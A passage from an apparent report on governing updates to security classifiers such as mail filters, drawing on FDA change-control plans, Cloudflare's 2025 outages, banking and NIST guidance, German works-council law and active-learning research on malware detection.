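The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often updates will occur, whether software will install them automatically, and whether all devices will receive the same version. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A typical entry would be retraining on new data from the same patient population and type of signal.

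The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data and set the pass marks beforehand. It should compare the modified device with both the original and the latest version, to guard against the slow deterioration in the mail filter example. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it records the result and does not release the change.

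The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For the mail filter, it could record that a retrain and a lower threshold might each be acceptable alone but block too much mail together.

The FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to need a new submission, so a manufacturer can't quietly widen its own limits. Departing from the plan would generally make a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seek seizure or an injunction. A security team has a much weaker control if it can raise its own false-positive limit whenever a candidate fails. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users what they changed, how they changed it and how the device now performs. A mail-filter vendor could give its customers the same information, with some details left out.

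Those omissions would be necessary because people who write phishing mail try to find out what a filter looks for, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance when a hospital installs new software. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned modifications, the testing methods and the performance requirements, but a vendor that published all this would be helping attackers. If they knew that the vendor would hold back any candidate with a false-positive rate above 0.055%, they could send harmless mail that resembled phishing and hope to make every candidate fail. They can also influence the training data by sending mail.

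Test data are also less reliable for security classifiers than for medical devices. Patient populations change, and the FDA wants manufacturers to plan for adding newer data, but attackers change their methods in response to the classifier itself, so a candidate that does well on last month's attacks may do badly on next month's. Responding to a new attack may also require a feature that nobody could have listed in the plan.

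The most serious difference is what happens when a change fails its test. By law, the FDA may approve a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes, so the manufacturer can keep the old version in use. But a mail filter that was adequate in January may not be in June. Its owners can copy the FDA's fixed pass marks, but they also need to decide in advance what to do if several retrains fail in a row. They might use temporary rules while someone investigates, or accept more false positives for a limited time.

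### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare sent its feature file to its network without a person's review or an adequate automatic check. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began a permission change that filled the file with duplicates. The program that built the file queried a table's column names without specifying the database, so under the new permissions the query also returned entries from an underlying database.

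The engineers were making the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This is normally a sensible precaution, but here it confused them. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one otherwise. The system sent each file to the entire network, so websites failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too.

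The first errors reached customers' traffic at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. By 13:37, the engineers were confident that the file had caused the errors and were working to restore an earlier version. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, and most traffic recovered after they installed a good one across the network at 14:30. The remaining services were back by 17:06.

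Customers on the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, where every request scored zero, could have stopped the wrongful blocking by changing their rules. But the control panel's login page depended on another service the outage had disabled, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not log in.

Cloudflare says in one place that the file doubled in size and in another that it more than doubled. Exactly doubling the usual 60 or so features would give about 120, well within the limit of 200, and the company doesn't explain the difference.

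In its original account, Cloudflare attributed the fault to a configuration file and did not mention retrained weights. In later posts, Cloudflare (2026) calls the cause an automatic update to its bot classifier and a failed rollout of the classifier, which could suggest that a newly trained model was at fault. A company that required approval only for retrained models would have let the change to the configuration file through.

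A reviewer reading all 288 files a day might have noticed a list several times its normal length, but a program can count the entries instantly. A reviewer of the database change would have had to know that a distant program relied on a query with no database name in it, which is easy to spot in hindsight. People who review classifiers probably wouldn't have seen a change to database permissions at all.

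The simplest effective control would have been an automatic check before publication that rejected any file with duplicate names or more than 200 features and kept the previous file in use. The software did check the feature limit, but only after the file had reached the machines that handle traffic, and the newer version crashed when a file exceeded the limit. Releasing the file to a small part of the network first would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

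The older software would also have needed a check on the model's output. It produced no errors, so a monitor that checked only for errors would have missed that the model was giving every visitor the same score.

### An urgent change on 5 December

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had a second outage, this time caused by a change that a person had made deliberately. Researchers had disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. To detect attacks that exploited it, Cloudflare was increasing how much of each web request its firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

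Cloudflare released this increase gradually. During the release, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They did this through a configuration system that sent changes to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

Switching off the tool triggered an old programming error in part of the network. Requests to the affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, failed for around 25 minutes. Engineers had used the same kind of switch several times before and followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule that ran another set of rules, and the code could not process the result.

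An approver would probably have allowed the change, since turning off an unused test tool sounds harmless. The novelty criterion might have helped, because engineers had never switched off this type of rule before. If the procedure had required someone to check for that, a trial on a few servers would have been the obvious next step.

The case also shows that the urgency of one change can affect how engineers handle another. The urgent firewall increase went through the slower system, but the switch-off that allowed it reached everyone at once. Emergency powers should apply only to a named change, not to everything engineers do while dealing with an emergency. Turning something off is not always safe. Restoring a complete earlier version is usually safer, because its parts have already run together.

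For an emergency release of the urgent phishing rule, the analyst on duty might name the rule, give a reason and cap the number of messages it can block. A program would record the release and remove the rule after 24 hours unless a reviewer renews it. Without an expiry date, nobody has to revisit the rule once the campaign is over, and it may block similar legitimate mail for years. The campaign may resume after the rule expires, so expiry should fall when someone is on duty.

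The reviewer has evidence that did not exist when the analyst released the rule. If the rule has quarantined 900 messages, the reviewer can read a random sample of 100. Finding four legitimate messages in the sample would suggest that the rule has quarantined about 36 legitimate messages in all, which is enough to justify searching the rest and narrowing the rule. The reviewer should also ask whether the change was urgent. If a third of a team's changes go through the emergency route, either its ordinary approvals are too slow or people are avoiding them.

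People authorised to make emergency changes also need access to the controls. Cloudflare says that in both outages its own security systems kept staff from tools they needed, and only a handful of people could use the emergency route around those systems. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026. But wider access gives attackers more accounts they could steal and use to change a classifier without approval, which is another reason to review every emergency change afterwards.

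### The remedies Cloudflare reported in May 2026

On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, as its software releases already did. A new system called Snapstone packages a change, monitors the network as the change spreads, and reverses the change if something goes wrong. If a file is unreadable, the software is supposed to keep using the last good one.

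These remedies match the faults closely and rely more on automatic limits than on extra approvals. They also allow frequent updates. One Cloudflare service started more than 50 releases in a week, often before earlier ones had finished. But the evidence that the remedies work comes from Cloudflare itself, and the claim about the two outages is hypothetical. Each team also chooses the measurements that define a healthy release. If the bot team measured failed requests but not wrongly blocked visitors, a repeat of the zero scores would go unnoticed.

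Cloudflare has also introduced written engineering rules that AI reviewers apply to all its code. If a change appears to break a rule, people have to review it as well. This process should be good at preventing repeats of known mistakes, such as the missing error handling in November. It is less likely to help with a change like December's if nobody has yet written a rule about it.

Some remedies also affect who bears the errors. In the service with the frequent releases, changes reach customers on the free plan first, so a bad one harms them first. When there is no good earlier file to fall back on, the software must either let traffic through unchecked or block it. Cloudflare has chosen to let traffic through if this happens to the bot model, which spares legitimate visitors but leaves websites exposed to bots. A bank and a small online shop might reasonably choose differently. After the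 December outage, Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers make this choice.

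## Choosing the reviewers and setting their powers

A person must approve lowering the mail filter's quarantine threshold, and the choice of that person may decide the outcome. In the earlier example, the lower threshold caught ten more malicious messages a day and blocked about 100 more legitimate ones. The head of the SOC would probably accept that because they have to clean up after successful attacks. The sales director would probably refuse because they answer for lost orders. Both positions are reasonable, but each considers only part of the harm.

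### Separating the author from the approver

The simplest rule is that nobody approves their own change. Authors know what they meant a change to do, so they easily overlook what else it does. The rule also prevents an attacker who steals one engineer's account from altering the classifier without a second person's approval. A repository can enforce the rule by blocking any change that only its author has approved, and by cancelling an approval if the author edits the file afterwards. An engineer who has a language model write a change should count as its author, since otherwise one person could both generate the change and approve it.

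Two approvers from the same small team may not judge a change independently. Engineers on such a team regularly review one another's work, so a reviewer who will soon need a quick approval has a reason to be lenient. If their manager rewards them for attacks caught, they also share a bias towards lower thresholds.

US banking regulators address the same problem in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued it jointly on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by reviewers with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

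One person rarely has the expertise, independence and standing to review a change alone. For the mail filter, a detection engineer from another team has the expertise and some independence, but may not be able to stop a release that the head of security wants. The sales director has the standing but can't tell whether the test data were sound. The two could review the change together. The agencies don't insist on a separate validation department, because they think the rigour of a review matters more than how the company is organised. But they warn about conflicting incentives between the people who build models and the people who validate them. A small company could borrow a reviewer from another team or hire one.

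In this scheme, users and business managers can supply context and question a model's assumptions, especially when its results are unexpected, but the agencies don't suggest giving them the power to stop it. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, but it should tell the relevant stakeholders about the model's limitations and restrict or closely monitor its use. These precautions resemble the cap on an emergency mail rule.

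SR 26-2 would cover only some of a bank's security classifiers. A statistical mail filter probably meets its definition of a model, but the definition excludes deterministic rule-based software, and so most hand-written detection rules. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language-model assistant that sorts alerts, although the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for these tools. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is unenforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so harm to a supplier that loses a contract because a bank's filter hid its bid may not count.

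A bank that buys its email filter may never see the code or the training data. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still recommend that the bank or an outside party validate the product and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. The bank's reviewer can't stop the vendor from retraining the filter, but may notice that it has suddenly started blocking twice as much mail and raise the bank's own threshold for blocking.

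### What each candidate knows

Model builders know what the training data contain and which weaknesses the tests missed. But they also want their work released, and they often choose the tests it has to pass. They should see every change to features and data, including changes elsewhere that could affect the model's inputs, such as the new database permissions at Cloudflare.

Detection engineers know the rules and exceptions around the model. They might notice that a candidate model already catches a phishing campaign, so a crude temporary rule can be removed. They may undervalue legitimate mail, because a missed attack embarrasses them more than a lost newsletter. They should review changes to rules, exceptions and thresholds, and any retraining outside the pre-approved range.

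A SOC analyst knows what normal activity looks like in their own organisation, as the university analysts did when they recognised the students' Cloudflare tunnels. But analysts also have to clear the alert queue, so they have an incentive to favour anything that shortens it, including a suppression rule that hides real attacks. They should see changes that add, remove or reword alerts.

The owner of an affected business service, such as the manager of accounts payable, knows which messages can't wait. The manager knows that nobody checks the quarantine on the last day of the quarter, while an engineer may consider quarantine a mild measure because recipients can release their mail. Service owners are likely to favour a permissive filter, because every blocked invoice harms their own department while a stolen password may harm someone else. They should see new thresholds, actions and exceptions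 that affect their mail, along with the planned release date.

Privacy and legal officers know which data the organisation may lawfully use and what it has promised staff and customers. They are more likely to be blamed for unlawful data use than for an attack that extra data might have revealed, which can make them too cautious. They also work for the employer, so they are poor substitutes for a staff representative. They should review any new data source, purpose, storage period or recipient, but they don't need to review ordinary retraining.

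Staff representatives may know how managers use the alerts, for example whether a security report on late-night logins has appeared in a performance review. They might also withhold consent to win a concession on an unrelated matter. They should see changes to what the system records about staff, who can read it and what happens to people it flags, but they don't need to see a rule about parcel-delivery scams.

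A vendor's customers know their own traffic. A hospital, for example, may regularly receive attachments that would look suspicious at a bank. Each customer wants a filter that suits its own mail, even if it works less well for the others. The vendor should send customers a summary of any change likely to alter verdicts, ideally early enough for them to test or delay it.

Outsiders whose mail, software or website the classifier may flag often know better than anyone that an item is harmless, because they made it. But attackers would also claim that their items are harmless, and an organisation can't always tell in advance which outsiders are attackers. Outsiders can safely see changes that work only if people know about them, such as a requirement that senders authenticate their mail, but they should not see the classifier's new threshold.

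### Powers before and after release

The weakest right a reviewer can have over a change is to be notified of it. A reviewer with a right to be consulted is asked for an opinion before the decision, but the decision-maker may ignore it. If the reviewer has a right to object and receive a reply, the decision-maker must answer any objection in writing before going ahead. A veto stops the change. A reviewer with rollback power can order the filter returned to the last version known to work after a change has been released.

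An organisation that runs its own mail filter might distribute these powers as follows:

| Role | Changes in question | Power before release | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Features, data, retrains | Proposes changes; consulted on other people's | Order a rollback |
| Detection engineer who did not write the change | Rules, exceptions, thresholds, retrains outside the pre-approved range | Veto | Order a rollback |
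| SOC analyst | Alerts, thresholds, suppression rules | Object, with a required reply | Order a rollback while on duty |
| Owner of the affected business service | Thresholds, actions, exceptions for important senders | Veto, which a senior manager can override | Order a rollback of these changes |
| Privacy or legal officer | New data or new uses of data | Veto | Order a halt to the collection or use |
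| Staff representative | Monitoring of staff | Object, with a required reply; veto where law or agreement provides one | Object, with a required reply |
| Customers who write to the organisation | New uses of their data | Receive notice | Object, with a required reply |
| Other outside senders | New requirements for senders | Receive notice | Object, with a required reply |

The table assigns rollback powers more freely than vetoes because a mistaken rollback usually does little harm. In the earlier examples, a day without a new retrain let through ten more malicious messages, while a faulty retrain blocked 500 extra legitimate ones a day. If both errors count equally, rolling back for a day makes sense when the retrain has more than about a 2% chance of being faulty. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false positive, the threshold rises to about 17%. One person can reasonably make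 that judgement at night, provided the ordinary approvers confirm or cancel the rollback the next day.

A veto keeps the current model in use, and drift may be making that model worse. This risk is easy to forget, so anyone who vetoes a change should have to give a reason and say what would lead them to withdraw the veto.

### Seats on a change board

US federal security standards already include a rule about who sits on the body that approves changes. Control CM-3 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers configuration changes. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the older fourth revision, which requires organisations to decide which types of change need control, consider the effect on security when approving or rejecting them, and keep records. In the fifth revision, an enhancement called CM-3(4) requires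 security and privacy representatives on the body that controls changes. CSF Tools lists this enhancement in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, along with a requirement to test changes before completing them.

myctrl.tools' *CM-3(4) Security And Privacy Representatives* reproduces NIST's explanation that configuration changes can have unintended side effects on security or privacy, and that experts may detect them early. The organisation chooses the representatives and the body they join. FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, specifies a configuration control board or similar body, according to Cloudaware's *CM-3(4) Security and Privacy Representatives (M)(H)*.

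Being a member of the board does not give a security representative a veto, and the control doesn't specify whether the board votes or its chair decides. *CM-3(4)* in SPARTA, a security framework for spacecraft, has a sample requirement that security representatives take part in all of the board's reviews and decisions, but it doesn't cover what happens if the other members outvote them.

CM-3(4) suits ordinary IT changes, where the people in charge might forget about security. The security team usually proposes changes to a security classifier, so its seat adds little independence. The privacy seat is more useful, since a privacy officer would probably question the mail filter's use of resignation notices. But CM-3(4) doesn't reserve a seat for the manager whose invoices go missing, so the organisation has to add one.

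### Disagreement and silence

If the SOC wants the lower threshold and the sales director vetoes it, they may disagree about the facts, which a further test could settle, or about how much each kind of error matters. Let *m* be the average harm from a missed attack and *b* the harm from a blocked legitimate message. The change is worthwhile if

10*m* > 100*b*

or, in other words, if a missed attack does more than ten times as much harm as a blocked message.

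Someone who answers for both missed attacks and blocked legitimate messages, such as the chief operating officer, should make that judgement. The head of security and the sales director each answer for only one. If the chief operating officer records that a missed attack is as harmful as 15 blocked legitimate messages, reviewers can use that ratio to settle the next few threshold proposals without another dispute. The current threshold should stay in force until the decision, unless an attack under way justifies an emergency release.

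Unlike other objections, a legal objection can't be outweighed by the number of thefts the filter would prevent. The chief operating officer can, however, get a second opinion on whether the filter may lawfully use resignation notices.

Reviewers may also fail to answer. If eight people each held a veto and each independently replied within a day 90% of the time, all eight would reply within a day to only 43% of proposals. With two approvers, the figure is 81%. Giving each approver an equally prompt deputy raises it to 98%.

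A change can go ahead if people with a right to be notified or consulted don't respond, but it should not go ahead without an approver's consent. Otherwise, people would have an incentive to submit doubtful changes when the approver is unlikely to respond, such as on a Friday afternoon. If the approver doesn't respond within a working day, the request could pass to the deputy, and after another working day to the senior manager who settles disagreements. An approver who repeatedly lets requests lapse probably needs more time for the job or needs to be replaced.

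### A legal veto: German works councils

Most of these powers exist only if the employer grants them. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and its members have rights under the Works Constitution Act, as a guide in Mitbestimmungspraxis (2020) explains. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act covers the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. According to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, the employer needs the works council's consent to act on such matters, and an arbitration board decides if the two can't agree. The board can therefore override the council's veto, and an employer that gets no answer from the council can turn to the board.

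The courts interpret the section broadly. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that a device need only be suitable for monitoring, whatever its purpose. Germany's highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, applied the section to a headset system in *1 ABR 16/23* (2024). Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2024) notes that the system couldn't record speech and that employees took headsets at random from a pool. A mail filter that logs each employee's messages by name looks much more suitable for monitoring than the headset system.

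The local works council nevertheless lost the headset case, because the right belonged to the company's central works council. The Bundesarbeitsgericht had reached the same conclusion about company-wide use of Microsoft Office 365 in *1 ABR 20/21* (2022), because the software made central monitoring possible. A company-wide mail filter would probably also fall to the central council. This spares the employer separate negotiations at every site, but the central council may be far from the office where a manager misuses the alerts.

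#### What happens when the software changes

Universität Leipzig's *Dienstvereinbarung zum Betrieb von Endpoint-Detection and Response Lösungen*, from August 2023, covers endpoint detection and response software, which watches computers for malicious files and unusual behaviour and tries to stop malicious programs from running. The university made the agreement with its staff council, the public-sector counterpart of a works council, under the law of Saxony. It may use the software's logs for purposes such as investigating security incidents and finding technical faults, but not for checking employees' performance. Only the software's security administrators and the computer centre's service desk have access. If the university takes action against an employee based on logs used in breach of the agreement, the action is void and the university must reverse it.

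The council has weaker rights over changes to the software. It can check compliance and demand the information it needs to do so. The university must tell it early about a new version with new functions, but the agreement gives it no veto over new versions. The university might not have to notify the council if retraining changed which behaviour the software flags without adding a function.

*Rechte/Beteiligung des Betriebsrats*, an annex to a works agreement at Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg, gives the works council advance notice of new software releases and requires co-determination for new applications, additional systems and interfaces to other systems. Under such terms, retraining a mail filter each week would require notice at most, but connecting it to personnel records would require the council's agreement.

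Tests can also affect staff. Under Universität Oldenburg's *Erläuterungen zur IT-Rahmen-DV* (2026), tests that use personal data require notice to the staff council, while other tests can start without it. Running a candidate model on employees' live mail would seem to require notice, even if the model's verdicts had no effect.

#### An airport's email search

At a German airport with about 1,800 employees, a 2010 agreement required the works council's consent before new IT systems went live. Under a separate clause, control measures to prevent offences had to comply with data protection law, and if a security threat required immediate action, the employer had to inform the council promptly afterwards.

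In 2017, the airport investigated criminal allegations against people including one of its managing directors. It examined his mailbox and those of other staff, and passed emails to an accounting firm and a law firm. The works council said it should have had a say. It demanded the names of the affected employees and the reason in each case, the deletion of the data held by the two firms, and an end to such searches without its consent except in security emergencies.

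In *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), the Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected all of the council's claims, which the first court had granted in full. It held that the council did not need the names and reasons to check whether the employer had complied with data protection law. It also held that when an employer violates a council's rights, the council can demand an end to the unlawful situation but not the reversal of its consequences.

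The dispute concerned a search of mailboxes, but the second point also matters for classifiers. A council might be able to get an unlawful monitoring model switched off but not undo what managers had done with its alerts. Leipzig's agreement partly addresses this problem with its clause on void personnel measures.

Works councils also depend on the systems they review. A council that objects to a new mail filter, for example, may have to send its objection through that filter, because the Bundesarbeitsgericht ruled in *7 ABR 50/14* (2016) that the mere technical possibility of monitoring did not entitle a works council to internet access separate from the employer's.

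#### Objections to the veto

Businesses complain that the right is too broad. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023), a digital industry association's submission to a parliamentary hearing, proposed limiting it to the actual use of data to monitor staff. This would avoid negotiations over software that nobody intends to use for monitoring. But a council can hardly know how managers will use a system's data until the system is running, so for security tools the veto would often come too late. *Dauerbrenner Software vs. Mitbestimmung*, a commentary by the law firm Luther, complains that some councils obstruct projects and exercise the right for its own sake. The arbitration board limits how long they can do so, but even a few weeks' delay can matter in security.

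A council also needs to understand what it is approving. Section 80 of the Act allows a council to bring in outside experts at the employer's expense to evaluate AI systems, according to the CHRO Association's *German AI Works Toolkit*. The association also recommends a standing joint committee on AI that meets even when no new system is under discussion. Such a committee could learn how the mail filter works before an urgent proposal arrives. EU law provides a weaker right. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must inform the works council before using a high-risk AI system at work, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). Co-determination can also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

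### Wider participation and its critics

Works councils represent employees, but suppliers whose invoices are quarantined have no elected representative. One argument for involving such people is fairness, since they are affected by errors they can't correct. Another is that they may know things the security team doesn't, such as that a payment provider is about to change the address it sends invoices from.

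Critics of participation mostly share these aims but doubt that companies will give participants any power. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers helped design the technology they would use. Large US corporations also adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Power to the People?* (2022) describes their aim as better products at lower cost. Their version did not have to benefit the participants and was very unlikely to empower them. A vendor does much the same when it asks customers to comment on the layout of its quarantine page but not on what goes into quarantine.

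Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much of the work goes unnoticed and unpaid, as when people classify photographs to pass a reCAPTCHA test. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who take part. Employees who press a "report phishing" button do this kind of work if the vendor uses their reports for retraining, but they get no say over the next model. *Power to the People?* adds that people can't participate without knowing they are doing so.

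Experts can consult stakeholders and then ignore them, and vague promises make this easier. Universität Potsdam's *IT-Rahmendienstvereinbarung*, for example, provides for involving affected staff in the planning of IT systems as far as technical and organisational possibilities allow, so a manager in a hurry may decide that little involvement is possible. A requirement to reply to stakeholders is harder to evade because it leaves a record, although a team could send everyone the same reply. If no proposal has changed after a year of objections, the consultation may be a formality.

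Sloane and colleagues use "participation as justice" to mean long-term partnerships based on mutual benefit, and they doubt that companies selling machine learning can form them. They also observe that companies may pay for consultation early on and then expect to extend a product to new settings without paying for more. This is a serious objection to any scheme that asks stakeholders about every change. Nobody could hold a workshop for each weekly retrain, but representatives could help set the pre-approved range once a year and so influence all 52 releases. A vendor would still need to consult again before using a range agreed with hospitals for law firms.

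Secrecy is a harder problem for security classifiers than for most other systems. If staff knew exactly which behaviour triggered a data-theft alert, the few who steal data could avoid triggering it. But stakeholders can judge much without such details. The Leipzig agreement sets out the purposes of monitoring, who may see the logs and what happens after misuse, without disclosing any detection rules. The mail filter's owner could likewise tell reviewers that small firms lose three times as much legitimate mail as large ones, without revealing which features cause the difference.

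If the detection method itself is in dispute, an outside expert under a duty of confidentiality could examine it and report to the representatives, who would have to trust the expert's conclusion. Letting the author of a change decide what to keep secret would be unwise, because the author could hide a weak argument along with a detection rule. The privacy officer might decide instead, after hearing from a detection engineer.

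Even this arrangement is difficult for outsiders, because an organisation can't ask every possible sender to sign a confidentiality agreement. The organisation could invite a few regular suppliers and newsletter publishers to comment on new requirements for senders. Someone who writes to it once a year would still depend on an internal reviewer to consider their losses.

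## Using human judgement in retraining

An approver can stop a retrained model, but people have more influence over it earlier, when they decide which examples go into the training data and what label each one gets. An accountant may know that a quarantined invoice is genuine, but this helps the next model only if someone turns it into a labelled example. In the mail filter's weekly retrain, every step leaves something for a person to decide:

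| Step | What a person can decide |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Whether to retrain now, wait for the scheduled date or repair something else |
| Selection | How many messages people will label, and which ones |
| Labelling | Whether each message is malicious, harmless or too unclear to use |
| Disagreement | Whose label stands, and whether the labelling instructions need changing |
| Data checks | Which labels or sources to leave out |
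| Training | How much old data to keep, and whether to start from the current model or from scratch |
| Record | What the team changed because of feedback, and what it declined to change |

### When to retrain

A classifier that nobody retrains can go out of date within months. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on a year of Android apps and found that its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of new apps. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

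F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low.

The simplest trigger for retraining is a fixed schedule. Studies of Android malware usually assume monthly updates, according to *DRMD* (2025). A fixed schedule is easy to administer, and attackers can't hasten or delay it, but it doesn't adjust to how fast attacks are changing.

A team could instead retrain when it detects drift. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) developed a score that might help detect it. They tested whether each input feature was associated with malware or with harmless files, first in the training data and then in newer data. The score rises when features keep their association and falls when they lose or reverse it. It correlated positively with F1, at 0.72 on Windows files and 0.58 on Android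 apps. But the calculation needs labels for the newer files, so a team would have to pay for labelling before it knew whether it had to retrain.

Some warning signs, such as a sudden rise in the share of mail that scores close to the threshold, can be detected without labels. They are ambiguous, so a person should look for the cause before retraining. An automated system might have responded to Cloudflare's sudden zero scores in November 2025 by retraining, which would not have fixed the faulty feature file.

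### Choosing what people label

Analysts cannot label every app. More than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month, and an analyst can examine about 80 a day, according to *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, one analyst would need about 3,750 working days to examine one month's apps.

Active learning is a way of spending this limited effort. The system picks the items whose labels seem likely to improve it most, people label them, and the team retrains the model with the new labels. The commonest selection rule is uncertainty. If *f*(*x*) is the model's estimate of the probability that item *x* is malicious, its uncertainty is

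*U*(*x*) = 1 − max(*f*(*x*), 1 − *f*(*x*))

An item with a score of 0.5 has the highest possible uncertainty, 0.5, while one with a score of 0.98 has an uncertainty of 0.02. Each month the system ranks the new items by *U* and sends analysts the top 200, or however many they have time to label.

This rule has an obvious weakness. A new kind of attack may look harmless to the model, which then gives it a confident score, and nobody ever checks it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a measure of how well an app fits in with apps whose labels are known. Their model assigns each app a position in an abstract space. Training draws malicious apps towards one another, especially those of the same family, and pushes malicious and harmless apps at least a distance of 2*m* apart. For a new app, the selection score is the sum of

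- the average of max(0, *d* − *m*) over nearby known apps that have the label the model predicts for the new one,
- the average of max(0, 2*m* − *d*) over nearby known apps that have the opposite label, and
- λ × (−log *c*),

where *d* is the distance to each known app, *c* is the model's confidence in its prediction and λ is a weight. Suppose *m* is 0.5 and the model predicts that a new app is harmless. If the nearby harmless apps are at a distance of 0.8 and the malicious ones at 0.6, the first two terms come to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the app is a good candidate for labelling even if the model is confident. If all its neighbours are harmless and at a distance of 0.2, both terms are zero.

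Chen and colleagues tested the method on apps from 2012 to 2018 and on a second collection from 2019 to 2021. About 90% of the apps in each were harmless. After training on the first year, they selected apps for labelling each month, updated the model and tested it on the following month's apps. The average error rates depended on the number of labels:

| Labels per month | Misses, 2012–2018 | False positives, 2012–2018 | Misses, 2019–2021 | False positives, 2019–2021 |
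|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 0.52% | 27.7% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 0.44% | 27.4% | 0.41% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 0.48% | 27.7% | 0.39% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 0.50% | 21.5% | 0.31% |

On the older collection, a detector without retraining missed 38% of malicious apps on average, and the best earlier method missed 14% with 200 labels a month. An analyst who labels 80 apps a day would need two and a half days to produce 200 labels, which is little work for such an improvement. On the newer collection, however, increasing the labels from 50 to 200 did not reduce misses, so a manager who doubles the labelling budget can't assume that the classifier will get better.

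#### Later tests of the method

Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) reran these experiments in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* and got less impressive results. They found that, in a typical month, between 10% and 40% of the test apps in the older collection had exactly the same features as an app in the training data, so the model could classify them from memory. When they removed these apps, the model's miss rate at 200 labels a month rose from 10.2% to 14.4% on the older collection and from 29.4% to 43.2% on the newer one. The method still beat its competitors, but its lead over the best of them shrank by about half on the newer collection. The higher miss rates are probably more useful, since a security team can often recognise a copy of known malware by simpler means.

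Haque and colleagues tested the method over a longer period. With 400 labels a month, it reached an F1 of 92.4% on the 2012–2018 collection but only 43% on LAMDA, which runs from 2013 to 2025. Their own system, CITADEL, reached 77.7% on LAMDA with the same number of labels. The low scores may be partly due to the data, because malicious apps make up less than 2% of LAMDA's apps from 2024, and F1, like precision, falls when attacks become rarer. This wouldn't explain the gap between the two systems, which were tested on the same apps, though the comparison comes from CITADEL's developers.

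CITADEL also learns from unlabelled apps. It makes two altered copies of each app's list of features, flipping about 1% of the entries in one and about 5% in the other. If the model is at least 95% confident about the first copy, training pushes it to give the second copy the same label. To choose apps for labelling, CITADEL adds up three scores, which favour apps with a small margin between the two classes, a large distance from any labelled app, and low confidence. With only two classes, margin and confidence measure the same thing, because a confidence of *c* gives a margin of *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1. The formula therefore combines distance with uncertainty and counts uncertainty twice.

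The finding least favourable to active learning comes from Minnei and colleagues, who compared eight selection methods. When 1% of each month's Windows files were labelled, a detector retrained on randomly chosen files had a recall of 67% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Three versions of uncertainty selection gave 59% to 60%, little better than the 57% without retraining. The best method, which selects files that are uncertain but also unlike one another, reached 69%. When 10% of the files were labelled, uncertainty selection did better than random choice and came within a few points of the 87% achieved with full labelling. On Android apps, with a simple linear model, uncertainty selection did better than random choice even at 1%.

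Minnei and colleagues conclude that selective labelling can save up to 90% of the work. But if their 1.5 million Windows files were spread evenly over two years, the remaining 10% would still be about 6,000 files a month, which is full-time work for four analysts each labelling 80 files a day. A smaller team would label so few files that the choice of selection method would matter most and the sophisticated methods would be least dependable. It should probably pick some of its files at random, which also helps to find threats the classifier missed.

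### Holding back uncertain items

Active learning affects the next model, but uncertain items also need a decision now. In an approach called rejection, the system gives no verdict on items it is likely to get wrong and holds them for a person to examine. *DRMD* points out that the same measures of uncertainty can often be used for both active learning and rejection.

*Transcending Transcend* (2020) presents a rejection system called Transcendent. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares how unusual a new item is with how unusual known items of the same class were. One of its measures, credibility, is roughly

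(known items of the class that are at least as unusual as the new one) / (all known items of the class)

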